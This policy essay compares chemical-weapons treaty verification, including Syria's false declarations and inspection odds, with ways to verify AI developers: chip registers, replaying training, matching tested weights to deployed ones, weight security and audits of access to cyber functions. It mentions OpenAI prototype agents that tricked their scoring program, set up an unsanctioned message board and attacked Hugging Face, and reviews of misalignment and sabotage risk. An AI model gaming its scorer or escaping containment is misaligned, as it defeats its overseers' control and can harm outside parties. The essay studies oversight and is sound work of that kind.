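Probably none of these laws would have forced OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. In California, most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether this exception covers OpenAI's agents, which tricked their scoring program and set up an unsanctioned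 message board.

The difficulty in Europe is that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Act does not cover such tests. Opponents can reply that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as something a developer sets out to do, and OpenAI's agents were supposed to be sealed off. A better argument for coverage is that the two-week notice can fall due while a model is still in training, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply before release. Even if that argument succeeds, the developer may only have to give notice that the model exists.

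California handles unreleased models better. It requires its largest developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. A treaty modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would need a similar requirement to cover unreleased models.

None of the three laws requires a company to say where it keeps copies of its weights, and none sets up routine checks of a company's figures against someone else's. The AI Act comes closest to such a check by requiring developers to document both the compute and the energy used in training, so an official could see whether the two are consistent. But the developer supplies both numbers and could falsify both so that they still match.

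The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. By contrast, the Convention requires its members to report every year on their programmes for protection against chemical weapons. Britain did so for 2024 on 4 April 2025, according to its annual report.

### Compute thresholds and hacking skill

The draft *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets its thresholds much lower. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and accept monitoring of them. Governments would also have to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

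At the chip speed assumed in the earlier example, 16 chips need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. A group small enough to stay off the register could therefore reach the monitored range but could hardly reach the ban. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $17,000, which thousands of university departments and small firms could afford. A run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ costs about $170 million. The draft would therefore produce many more declarations than any law in force, and the body receiving them would have to be correspondingly larger than the OPCW's system, in which Britain's full reports come from fewer than a hundred organisations.

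The draft aims to stop the development of superintelligence, so hacking skill is incidental to it. Training compute is a tolerable guide to hacking skill across successive models that one developer trains in the same way, but a poor guide across developers. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that is roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Meta's figure. DeepSeek's technical report nevertheless shows its model ahead of Meta's on most coding tests. The EU's threshold would have covered Llama 3.1 405B but missed DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 did better on those tests. Programming is only part of hacking, but there is no obvious reason to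 expect the other skills to follow compute more closely.

Lower thresholds catch more of the models that matter. The distilled model in the earlier example took 6 × 10²² FLOP to train. No law in force would cover it on compute alone, but the draft would put it in the monitored range. Further training of an existing model is harder to catch at any threshold. Training an open-weight model with 100 billion weights on a billion tokens of successful break-ins takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single eight-chip server could do in about two days. A rule could add the compute from the original training to the total, which would make the altered model declarable, but its owner would still have to volunteer the information.

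### Syria's false declaration

Syria is an example of a government that chose to leave things out of its declaration. It joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus. According to OPCW (2023), Syria prepared its declaration with help it had requested from the organisation's staff, and filed it on 23 October. Lederer (2013) reported in *Chemical watchdog* that it listed 41 facilities at 23 sites, about 1,300 tons of chemicals and 1,230 unfilled munitions.

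Measured against Syria's declaration, the process was a success. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *OPCW completes first round of verification activities in Syria* (2013) reported that, within days of the filing, inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 sites and confirmed Syria's information at 37 of the 41 facilities. The chemicals left the country in 2014, and other members destroyed them.

In April 2014 the OPCW set up a team to look into gaps in Syria's declaration. Under its questioning, Syria admitted to another production plant, four more research sites and several thousand more munitions, according to the OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team*. It also acknowledged research on five undeclared chemical warfare agents. Some of these admissions came only after laboratories had found traces. Al-Bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020) reports that almost three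 years into the process, samples still contained four agents whose presence Syria had not adequately explained.

Syria had amended its declaration 17 times by September 2021 and 20 times by October 2024. The later figure comes from *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, an opinion article by Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights. He counts 26 unresolved issues, but the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 issues raised by the organisation since 2014, of which 7 are resolved and 19 remain open. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had and settle the open issues. Syria did neither, and no member used its right to demand a challenge inspection.

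The situation changed when Assad fell in December 2024. The new government let inspectors into places that the old one had never declared, and by May 2026 they had visited more than 20 of over 100 suspected locations. In August 2025 they took samples from rotting barrels buried at one site and found a chemical warfare agent. Further samples in January 2026 contained a second agent. The government also handed over 34 boxes of documents, containing more than 50,000 pages.

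Evidence disappeared in Syria even though the government was cooperating with inspectors. In August 2025, experts from Assad's weapons programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the government to leave them in place, but considered a visit too dangerous until January. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), inspectors learned on arrival that somebody had removed the cylinders on 24 December. The cylinders had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard, where inspectors found components that may have come from them. The government opened an investigation.

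The biggest discovery came in May 2026, in the north of the coastal region and in central Syria. According to Abdulghany, inspectors found more than 70 rockets and bombs, ingredients for sarin, and equipment for mixing and storing it. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (Arab News) adds that some of the bombs matched those dropped in two attacks in 2017, more than three years after Syria had supposedly declared all its chemical weapons.

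The physical evidence makes an innocent explanation hard to believe, and the OPCW had already concluded that the old regime withheld information, though Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of assigning blame too quickly. Syria then declared 42 of the bombs, and the OPCW verified their destruction in August. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reports that this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. In early November, inspectors found what they believe is more equipment from the programme.

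Inspectors had confirmed almost everything on Syria's list, but checking whether the list was complete required other evidence, such as samples, documents and accounts from people who had worked in the programme. The declaration still helped because it committed Syria to specific claims that could prove false, and each inconsistency gave the OPCW grounds for another question. That pressure led Syria to disclose several thousand munitions while Assad was still in power, but not the weapons he most wanted to keep, which stayed hidden for more than 12 years.

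An AI agent hidden by a government would leave less evidence than rotting barrels, since an operator can wipe a drive in an afternoon. Inspectors would have to rely more on documents and people, like the experts who revealed the cylinders near Aleppo. California's law already protects certain employees at AI developers who report catastrophic risks. An AI treaty could extend that protection to anyone who tells the international body about an undeclared model, although it would do little to protect an employee of a government like Assad's.

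## How chemical plants are chosen and inspected

A declaration makes a chemical plant eligible for a routine inspection, but most declared plants go years without one. In 2024 the OPCW inspected 200 industrial sites. Because it can't visit every site each year, the treaty ranks sites by danger, and the OPCW visits the riskiest ones regularly and selects from the rest at random.

### Risk for some plants, a lottery for others

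The rules are in the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces. Part VI covers Schedule 1 sites, Part VII covers Schedule 2, Part VIII covers Schedule 3, and Part IX covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. Part II contains general rules for all of them. The inspection notice for Schedule 1 sites comes from Part III, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces.

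| Site | How the OPCW chooses it | Minimum notice | Maximum time on site | Limit on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | By risk | 24 hours | Depends on risk | None fixed |
| Schedule 2 | By risk | 48 hours | 96 hours | Two a year |
| Schedule 3 | Weighted lottery | 120 hours | 24 hours | Two a year, plus a national cap |
| Unlisted chemicals | Weighted lottery | 120 hours | 24 hours | Two a year, plus a national cap |

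Schedule 1 sites are few and small. A member country may make these chemicals at one main facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and at a few others that make up to 10 kilograms a year. Inspectors can leave monitoring instruments at these sites between visits. According to figures from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, inspectors have visited Britain's main facility, at the military research site Porton Down, once in every odd-numbered year since 2013 and not at all in even-numbered years, so its staff could probably guess when the next visit will come.

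Inspectors first visit a new Schedule 2 plant within a year of its first declaration. They assess how toxic the plant's chemicals are, how much it stores, how much it could make and how easily it could switch to making weapons. The OPCW uses this assessment to decide how often to return, and must choose dates the plant cannot predict.

A computer draws the plants to inspect from the other two groups. The OPCW weights the draw to spread inspections fairly around the world and to select plants with more worrying characteristics more often. The number of these inspections a country may receive in one year is capped at 20, or at three plus 5 percent of the number of its declared Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites, whichever is lower.

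In 2024 Britain had about 70 such sites, so its cap was 3 + 0.05 × 70 = 6.5, or six whole inspections, and it received six. The cap reaches 20 at 340 sites and goes no higher. US regulations state only the maximum of 20 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021). A country with 20 sites could have a fifth of them inspected in a year, while a country with 1,000 could have at most 2 percent. The cap spreads the burden among members, but it also means that a plant is least likely to be inspected in the countries with the most plants, where it is easiest to hide.

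### Four days at a thiodiglycol plant

The plant in the earlier example, which makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, is a Schedule 2 site. At least 48 hours before the inspectors arrive, the OPCW tells the government which plant they will visit and who is coming. The government has one hour to acknowledge the message. It may strike any inspector off the OPCW's general list in advance, without giving a reason, but at this stage it can no longer object to anyone on the team.

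Officials may check the team's equipment at the border and must help the team reach the plant within 12 hours of entering the country. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security hosts the visit and escorts the inspectors. The plant's managers brief the team on the site and its safety rules for up to three hours, and the team then has 96 hours to work.

The inspectors follow the chemical through the plant. They can look at where raw materials arrive, the pipes and flow meters, the outside of the reaction vessels, the storage tanks and the waste treatment. They may not operate any equipment, but they can ask the staff to do so. They can interview anyone who works there, but a government official sits in and may object to questions unrelated to the inspection. Their hosts take any photographs they want.

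Much of an inspection consists of checking the plant's records. Manufacturers can make thiodiglycol from ethylene oxide and hydrogen sulphide, and each tonne of ethylene oxide yields at most about 1.39 tonnes of product. To make the declared 40 tonnes, the plant needs roughly 29 tonnes of ethylene oxide. Suppose its invoices and tank readings show that it used 34 tonnes, enough for 47 tonnes of thiodiglycol. Some loss is normal, but the managers would have to explain the 7-tonne difference. At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors have a right to the records they need for this comparison.

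Inspectors also take samples to check for listed chemicals that the plant has not declared. Plant staff normally draw the samples while the inspectors watch, and the government may keep duplicates in case it disputes the result.

A visit to a plant chosen by lottery is much lighter. The inspectors have 24 hours, they see records only if the government agrees that this would help, and sampling is optional. In Britain, inspectors took samples on one of the six visits to unlisted-chemical plants in 2024 and one of the three in 2025. The plant also gets five days' notice, which is long enough to move drums and tidy the paperwork, but probably not always long enough to remove every trace of a nerve agent from pipes and drains.

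Within 24 hours of finishing an inspection, the team goes through its preliminary findings with its hosts and leaves them a written copy. It then has ten days to write a final report, which may contain only facts relevant to the treaty, and the government can attach comments. The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) gives teams standard forms for both documents, so that inspectors in different countries record the same things. If something remains unclear, the Director-General asks the government to explain it, and takes the matter to the Executive Council if the explanation is unsatisfactory. Most reports do not reach the Council, and all five of Britain's inspections in 2025 closed without an unresolved issue.

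### Keeping a plant's secrets

A competitor could learn a lot from four days in a chemical plant. A reaction's temperature or catalyst can be worth more than the product in the tanks, and companies often keep such details secret because a patent would make them public.

The treaty protects secrets partly by limiting what plants must declare. A Schedule 2 plant declares the exact amounts it handles, but a Schedule 3 plant gives its production only as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. A plant that makes unlisted chemicals doesn't have to name them. During a visit, inspectors may ask only for what they need, and they focus mainly on the parts of the plant that make the declared chemicals. After the first visit to a Schedule 2 plant, the government and the OPCW negotiate a facility agreement, which can specify the areas and documents open to inspectors on later visits.

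The treaty's annex on confidentiality covers the information inspectors take away, and it binds members as firmly as the main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Each inspection report carries one of four markings, from "unclassified" to "highly protected". One of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons asked for its name to be treated as highly protected, and OPCW (2025), a report on the organisation's work in 2024, still calls it only "a State Party".

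The system protects companies less well once a secret has leaked. The OPCW is not liable if a member of its staff breaks confidentiality. The Director-General can discipline the person and lift their immunity from prosecution, but neither step makes the information secret again or compensates the company for the loss.

### How companies came to accept inspectors

Before the Convention, arms control rarely affected private firms. There were a few exceptions, such as inspections of missile factories under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, but those factories already worked for the military. The Convention reached makers of plastics, dyes and pesticides that had nothing to do with weapons. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), written shortly after governments signed the Convention by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, examined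 how this would affect American industry.

It found that the major American chemical companies supported the treaty and thought getting rid of chemical weapons was worth some extra regulation. Their main worry was industrial espionage, because the multinational inspection teams could include people from rival countries with competing industries. Companies also expected the costs to be higher than officials assumed. The burden would be proportionately greater for small firms, some of which did not yet know the treaty would apply to them.

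The Office thought the threat of espionage was real but manageable. A rival who wants a formula has easier ways to get it, such as hiring away an employee, so inspections might add only slightly to the danger. Companies could cover sensitive equipment before the inspectors arrived. The Office also recommended that the government help firms work out what to hide and test their preparations in mock inspections. Its reviewers included people from DuPont, Dow and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American lobby, so it was well placed to know what large companies feared, though less able to speak for small ones.

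Trial inspections had already done much to make inspection acceptable. From the late 1980s, while the talks were still going on, governments ran them at working chemical plants and reported the results to the negotiators in Geneva. A paper from the period by IAI, an Italian institute of international affairs, drew on these trials to identify ways to stop inspectors from taking confidential information. The trials gave companies a chance to learn what inspectors would want to see, and negotiators a chance to drop demands that would reveal secrets without helping to catch violators.

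Industry representatives also helped draft the treaty. They advised the negotiators on declaration forms, thresholds and inspection procedures, and publicly backed a global ban at a conference in Canberra in 1989. In Britain, "intensive consultations" with the industry preceded the treaty's entry into force, according to guidance for inspected firms from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The industry's influence shows in the production ranges, the fixed time limits and the agreements for individual plants, which all reduce what companies have to reveal.

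Companies had other motives too. The Alcolac case had shown that a chemical company could end up in the newspapers for supplying an ingredient of mustard gas, and inspections could make it easier for the industry to show that it was not helping to make chemical weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the treaty eventually to loosen some export controls between members, which would give American firms a strong commercial reason to support it.

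Companies supported the treaty, but they wanted the US government to protect their data from freedom of information requests and to pay for damage caused by dishonest inspectors. The Office warned that firms might also sue to keep foreign inspectors out, since the US Constitution restricts searches of private property, and that lawsuits could cause long delays. Congress had to solve these problems in the law that put the treaty into effect.

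### Fewer visits since the pandemic

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, and it has not yet returned to that number. The table's figures up to 2023 come from the budget in OPCW (2023), and those for 2024 come from the organisation's report on that year.

| Year | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Unlisted chemicals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
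| 2018 | 11 | 42 | 19 | 169 | 241 |
| 2019 | 11 | 42 | 19 | 169 | 241 |
| 2020 | 7 | 16 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| 2021 | 13 | 22 | 7 | 38 | 80 |
| 2022 | 11 | 49 | 10 | 110 | 180 |
| 2023 (planned) | 11 | 49 | 10 | 130 | 200 |
| 2024 | 11 | 42 | 10 | 137 | 200 |

For 2024, the OPCW planned 49 visits to Schedule 2 plants and 130 to plants making unlisted chemicals. It reached its overall total of 200 inspections, but seven visits shifted from Schedule 2 plants to the less risky unlisted-chemical plants. The shift also saved time, because a Schedule 2 inspection took an average of 18 inspector-days that year (one inspector working for one day), compared with about 8 for an unlisted-chemical plant. The number of inspections is therefore a poor measure of how much inspecting has taken place.

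The members had called the cut to 200 inspections temporary and expected to return to 241 in 2026. In November 2025 they instead approved 210 for 2026 and postponed the return to 241 until 2027 (OPCW, 2025). In a statement to that meeting, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India urged the organisation to ensure that the 241 inspections take place in 2027. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026), the UK government supported the return to 241 and more money from the regular budget for the missions in Syria.

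Travel costs alone do not explain the delay. The OPCW's estimate for 2025 comes to about €17,500 per inspection for travel, interpreters and equipment, so the 31 inspections missing from the 2026 plan would cost around €540,000, less than 1 percent of that year's €82.9 million budget. This excludes salaries, and inspectors have other work. In 2024, non-routine missions took up 820 inspector-days, more than a third as many as all industry inspections. The OPCW also has trouble collecting its income, as 32 members were behind on their payments when the 2026 budget passed.

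### The odds of getting caught

Whether a few hundred visits a year can deter anyone depends on how likely they are to expose a cheat. Call the yearly chance that a plant receives an inspection *s*, and the chance that an inspection reveals a breach *d*. The chance of getting caught in any one year is then *s* × *d*, and the chance of escaping is 1 − *s* × *d*. If each year is independent of the others, a cheat escapes for *t* years with probability (1 − *s* × *d*)ᵗ. The chance of detection within *t* years is therefore

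1 − (1 − *s* × *d*)ᵗ.

From 2016 to 2025, the OPCW made 40 visits to British plants that produce unlisted chemicals. An average of 77 organisations a year declared such production, so the yearly chance of a visit, *s*, was about 5.2 percent. The chance for an eligible plant is probably a little higher, because some declared plants are too small to inspect. Geers gives a figure of about 5,000 industrial sites worldwide, so the 147 lottery visits of 2024 would have reached roughly 3 percent of them.

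Nobody has published a reliable measurement of *d*. The table assumes 50 percent.

| Plant | Yearly chance of a visit | Chance of detection within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery plant in a country with 1,000 sites, at the national cap | 2% | 10% |
| Lottery plant, rough world average | 3% | 14% |
| British plant making unlisted chemicals | 5.2% | 23% |
| British Schedule 2 plant | 10.5% | 42% |

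The last column is sensitive to the assumption. For the British plant making unlisted chemicals, the chance of detection over ten years falls to 10 percent if inspectors notice only a fifth of breaches, and rises to 38 percent if they notice nine-tenths. Repeated visits may also help less than the formula implies. If half of all cheats hid their work too well for any inspector to find, and the other half would be caught at the first visit, the ten-year chance would be 21 percent instead of 23, but it could never rise above 50 percent however long the inspections continued.

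Odds like these can still deter a company. If the chance of detection is 23 percent, cheating pays on average only when the gain is more than 23 percent of the loss from getting caught. A company that stood to gain €1 million by cheating would lose money on average if getting caught cost it more than about €4.3 million. Losing the plant's licence and customers and seeing its managers imprisoned could easily be worse than that. Managers also have to worry that employees may talk, whether or not an inspector comes.

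A cheat who needs several plants is more likely to be caught. If a government ran a secret programme at five declared plants with the British odds, the chance that inspectors would catch at least one within ten years would be 73 percent. The government would do better to build a separate, undeclared site. This would be slower and more expensive than using an existing factory, and the construction and purchases might attract the attention of foreign intelligence services. Routine inspections can therefore hinder a weapons programme even if they never find it.

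Deterrence fails when the breach is short, because the chance of detection within a single year is only 2.6 percent at the British plant. It also fails when the violator has little to fear from being caught. A company has to answer to its government, but a government that orders the cheating will not prosecute itself and may expect powerful allies to protect it from other members. At an undeclared site, *s* is zero, so routine inspections have no chance of detecting a breach, however skilled the inspectors are or however many years they have.

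### What inspectors do not look for

Undeclared sites are the largest gap. Syria's first declaration, which OPCW (2026) calls "neither accurate nor complete", left several out.

Other gaps are deliberate. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine do not have to declare this to the OPCW or admit its inspectors. The exemption saves hospitals and universities a lot of trouble, but 100 grams of a nerve agent contains thousands of lethal doses. A state that wants to poison one opponent, as Russia did, needs far less than industry inspections could detect.

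At lottery plants, the inspectors' particular aim is to check that there are no Schedule 1 chemicals. At Schedule 2 plants and some Schedule 1 sites, but not at lottery plants, the treaty also specifically requires them to check that nobody has diverted the declared chemical. Suppose a factory makes 6,000 tonnes of phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, and secretly sends 200 tonnes to an army. Its declared range of 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes would still be accurate. Inspectors might notice the diversion in the factory's records, but they could see those records only by agreement.

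The last group of plants covers organic chemicals, which contain carbon, and chlorine is not one of them. A factory that makes only chlorine therefore has nothing to declare and is left out of the lottery, so it receives no routine visits, even though Syrian forces dropped chlorine on their own citizens. Inspecting every chlorine factory would be expensive and would probably achieve little, because water companies and many other buyers hold the gas legitimately.

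No routine inspection of a commercial plant is publicly known to have uncovered a chemical weapons programme. Supporters of the system can argue that inspections deter such programmes, while sceptics can argue that inspectors looked in the wrong places. The inspection record fits both explanations. Syria's programme supports the sceptics' view where governments are concerned, but it is weak evidence about private companies, which have more to lose and less power to keep inspectors away.

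## What inspectors could check at an AI developer

Inspectors at an AI developer would have to confirm specific claims, because they would have no physical substance to trace. Four claims matter most for offensive AI agents: that the developer trained only what it declared, that the model in use is the one testers examined, that copies of the weights are only where they should be, and that only approved users can access powerful cyber functions.

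### Counting chips and re-running part of the training

A check on training would start with the hardware. A treaty body would keep a register of advanced chips and record each sale and move. Inspectors would visit a data centre, compare the chips' serial numbers with the register, read the electricity meters and check the records of which jobs ran on which chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues list chip registers and reviews of computing logs among the tools for enforcing a limit on training. They also propose chips that stop working beyond a set number of FLOP, but they concede that tools that require hardware changes are the furthest from ready.

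Inspectors could count chips today at any site that let them in, but a count would show only the maximum computation the chips could perform. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, ten times what the declared training run needed. To check whether the rest really served customers, inspectors would have to rely on job records written by the developer.

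Inspectors can test those records by repeating a small part of the training:

1. During the run, the developer saves a snapshot of the model every hour and keeps the text it trained on in that hour.
2. It immediately sends inspectors a fingerprint of each snapshot and each hour's text, so that it can't rewrite them later.
3. After the run, inspectors pick some of the hours at random.
4. For each one, a trusted computer loads the snapshot from the start of the hour, repeats the training on the recorded text and compares the result with the next snapshot.

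The example run lasts 833 hours. Suppose the developer spent 42 of them training a secret model and invented the snapshots for that time. Those hours provide 6 × 10²³ FLOP, ten times what the small distilled model in the earlier example needed. Inspectors who repeated 10 random hours would have about a 40 percent chance of exposing the fraud, and repeating 59 would raise this to 95 percent. The longer check takes 7 percent of the original compute, or 25 days on a cluster a tenth of the size.

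The check depends on a repeated calculation giving the same answer, which isn't guaranteed. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and small differences can grow during training. Inspectors could accept small mismatches, but a developer might use them to hide cheating. They could instead require the developer to perform operations in a fixed order, which seems to slow the work only slightly. Either way, the developer has to plan for the check before the run starts, because nobody can recreate missing snapshots afterwards.

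Re-running training shows how a declared model was trained, but it can't show that the developer trained nothing else. Short runs are especially easy to miss. Further training on a billion tokens of successful break-ins would take the 10,000 chips two and a half minutes. If the developer hid this inside one of the 833 hours, inspectors would have only a 7 percent chance of finding it with the 59 repeats.

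Training may also move to places where inspectors aren't looking. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread large training runs over several sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. They add that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. A register that left out gaming chips would be much easier to run but would have a large gap.

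### Matching the tested model to the one in use

A company could submit a weak model for testing and run a stronger one. To prevent this, testers would take a fingerprint of the weights they examined, and inspectors would later compare it with a fingerprint of the weights on the company's servers. Developers often compress a model before selling access to it, so testers would need a fingerprint for every version in use. The check requires only ordinary software and access to the servers. But the company controls those servers, so it could load the tested weights for the visit and replace them the next day.

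Checking a sample of the model's answers would make this trick harder. The company would record each request and answer, along with the random numbers the model used to choose its words, and send fingerprints of these records to the inspectors. Inspectors would then run a random sample of the requests through the tested weights and compare the answers. A verifier who knows the hardware, the software and how many requests a chip was handling at once can predict a model's output exactly. If the company had used another model for 1 percent of its answers, 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance of revealing it.

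Repeating those answers requires the weights, and the company may not trust anyone else with them. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by letting others check mathematically that a computer did a calculation correctly, without seeing the secret numbers that went into it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes one such system, FlashProve. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them, and then proves that those weights produced a given answer. Anthropic staff and outside cryptographers did the work, and they suggest it could help verify limits on AI development.

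*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the prototype's proofs at 70 to 95 times. No company would accept that for every answer, but proving one answer in 10,000 would add about 1 percent to the total computation. The company would have to record all its answers before learning which ones the inspectors had chosen.

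*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) offers a way to verify inference with less computation, for services that already use encryption to keep data private. On one step of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, it was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method of the time, but its guarantees are weaker. Inspectors might use something like it for everyday checks and demand full proofs when a result looked wrong.

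Neither method helps much against a company that misuses a hidden model sparingly. Suppose a service gives 100 million answers a day and proves 10,000 of them. If it used an undeclared model for 100 answers, the sample would have a 1 percent chance of including any of them. A company could also leave those answers out of its records. Checks on answers to customers would also miss internal prototypes like the one that attacked Hugging Face, so inspectors would need to compare all the recorded work with the amount the chips could have done.

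### Where the copies of the weights are

Inspectors can easily confirm that listed copies exist. The developer gives the location and keeper of each copy, and inspectors go there and take its fingerprint. This would catch careless record-keeping, but visits to listed sites can't rule out unlisted copies, which are the dangerous ones.

Harack and colleagues are optimistic about verifying what happens in data centres but not about cyber weapons, which they say states can develop and stockpile in secret. They conclude that robust agreements on creating such weapons are infeasible. By this reasoning, the training of a frontier model in a data centre should be easier to verify than what happens to the model once it fits on a portable drive and can be hidden like a cyber weapon.

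Inspectors could instead check how hard it would be for a copy of a model to escape. Devices on the network could measure everything that leaves the building, but a company that sells a model's answers has to let some data out. A service that produces a million tokens a second sends about 4 megabytes of text a second. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about three days. A thief who hid the weights in 1 percent of the traffic would need 290 days. Before the theft was complete, the company might notice it or release a better model.

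A stronger defence is to make stolen files useless. Some leading AI chips already offer confidential computing, which protects data while the chip processes it and lets an outsider confirm which software is running. If the weights were readable only inside such chips, a thief would also need the key. Harack and colleagues still list resistance to extremely sophisticated attacks as a research topic. Encryption also doesn't stop an owner who has the key from keeping a secret copy.

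Developers have their own reasons to guard their weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security and sealed-off environments for training and testing among the company's measures to block harm. Inspectors could examine these defences to judge how hard a theft would be, but they couldn't rule out that one had already happened.

### Who gets the strongest cyber functions

Companies already give some users more access than others. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would initially limit the most powerful cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers. Anthropic makes organisations apply for access to Mythos.

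An inspector could check such a system with standard auditing methods. The company would provide its list of approved users, and the inspector would pick some at random and confirm who they are and why they need access. The inspector would then search the logs for requests that ran without safeguards and check that each came from someone on the list. The inspector's colleagues would also open ordinary accounts and ask for things the model should refuse. If the model refused all 300 test requests, they could be 95 percent confident that it lets through fewer than one in 100 requests of that kind. Even if the safeguards fail only once in 200 attempts, a determined attacker who tries 1,000 times will succeed about five times.

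A worse failure is a group of users whom the safeguards don't cover at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these chats went unfiltered from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the filters, until April 2026. A company could make the same mistake with cyber safeguards. Inspectors with ordinary accounts would have found the filters working, so they would need a list of every route to the model, including those used by contractors, staff and resellers. They would have to test each one, and a dishonest company could still leave a route off the list.

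Approval is also weak evidence of how an account will be used later. An approved user may have their password stolen or turn to crime, and the safeguards cannot reliably distinguish defence from attack. A company could suspend the account once it noticed the misuse, but nobody can suspend access to a stolen copy of the weights.

### A data centre that neither side controls

Many of these checks would work better if someone could examine the weights, logs and training data without being able to keep them. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that rival countries would build, guard and inspect together. Suppose China wanted to test an American developer's model:

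1. Both countries inspect the centre's hardware and then monitor it continuously.
2. The developer's own data centre produces commitments to its code, data and weights as it works.
3. The developer sends the actual files to the joint centre in encrypted form, and the centre confirms that they match the commitments.
4. China sends its secret tests, also encrypted.
5. The centre runs the tests and releases only the results.

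The commitments could come from confidential computing on existing chips, or new devices in the network could produce commitments to all the data passing between machines, inside enclosures that both countries had inspected. The devices would not need the most advanced manufacturing, so rivals could make them together. Harack and colleagues think this hardware might take as little as several months to design, build and install, but they say the cost and difficulty of using it on a large scale are unknown. Adding new functions to AI chips would take years. It would also require more trust, because nobody can verify the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

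They judge that countries cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. This estimate looks reasonable for sites that inspectors know about. It depends on governments paying for equipment before they agree on a treaty, and the authors say that nothing will happen without political will.

The joint centre would be a prime target for spies because it would receive the weights of one leading model after another. A member might also write a test that secretly copied the weights into its results. Limiting each result to a kilobyte would help, because smuggling out a terabyte of weights would then take a billion tests. The developer's government would still want to read the test program before it ran, while the country that wrote it would want to keep the questions secret so that nobody could train a model to pass. Harack and colleagues suggest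 making the testing equipment open to everyone and keeping only the content of the tests secret. This seems workable for a set of questions, but harder for a practice network, because its layout is itself the content that must stay secret.

### What outside reviewers have seen

So far, AI companies have given outside reviewers access voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents the companies use internally. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic showed the reviewers five passages it had withheld from the public and answered more than two dozen of their questions.

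In its next major assessment, in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment here means that models act against their developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the company's internal version of the assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

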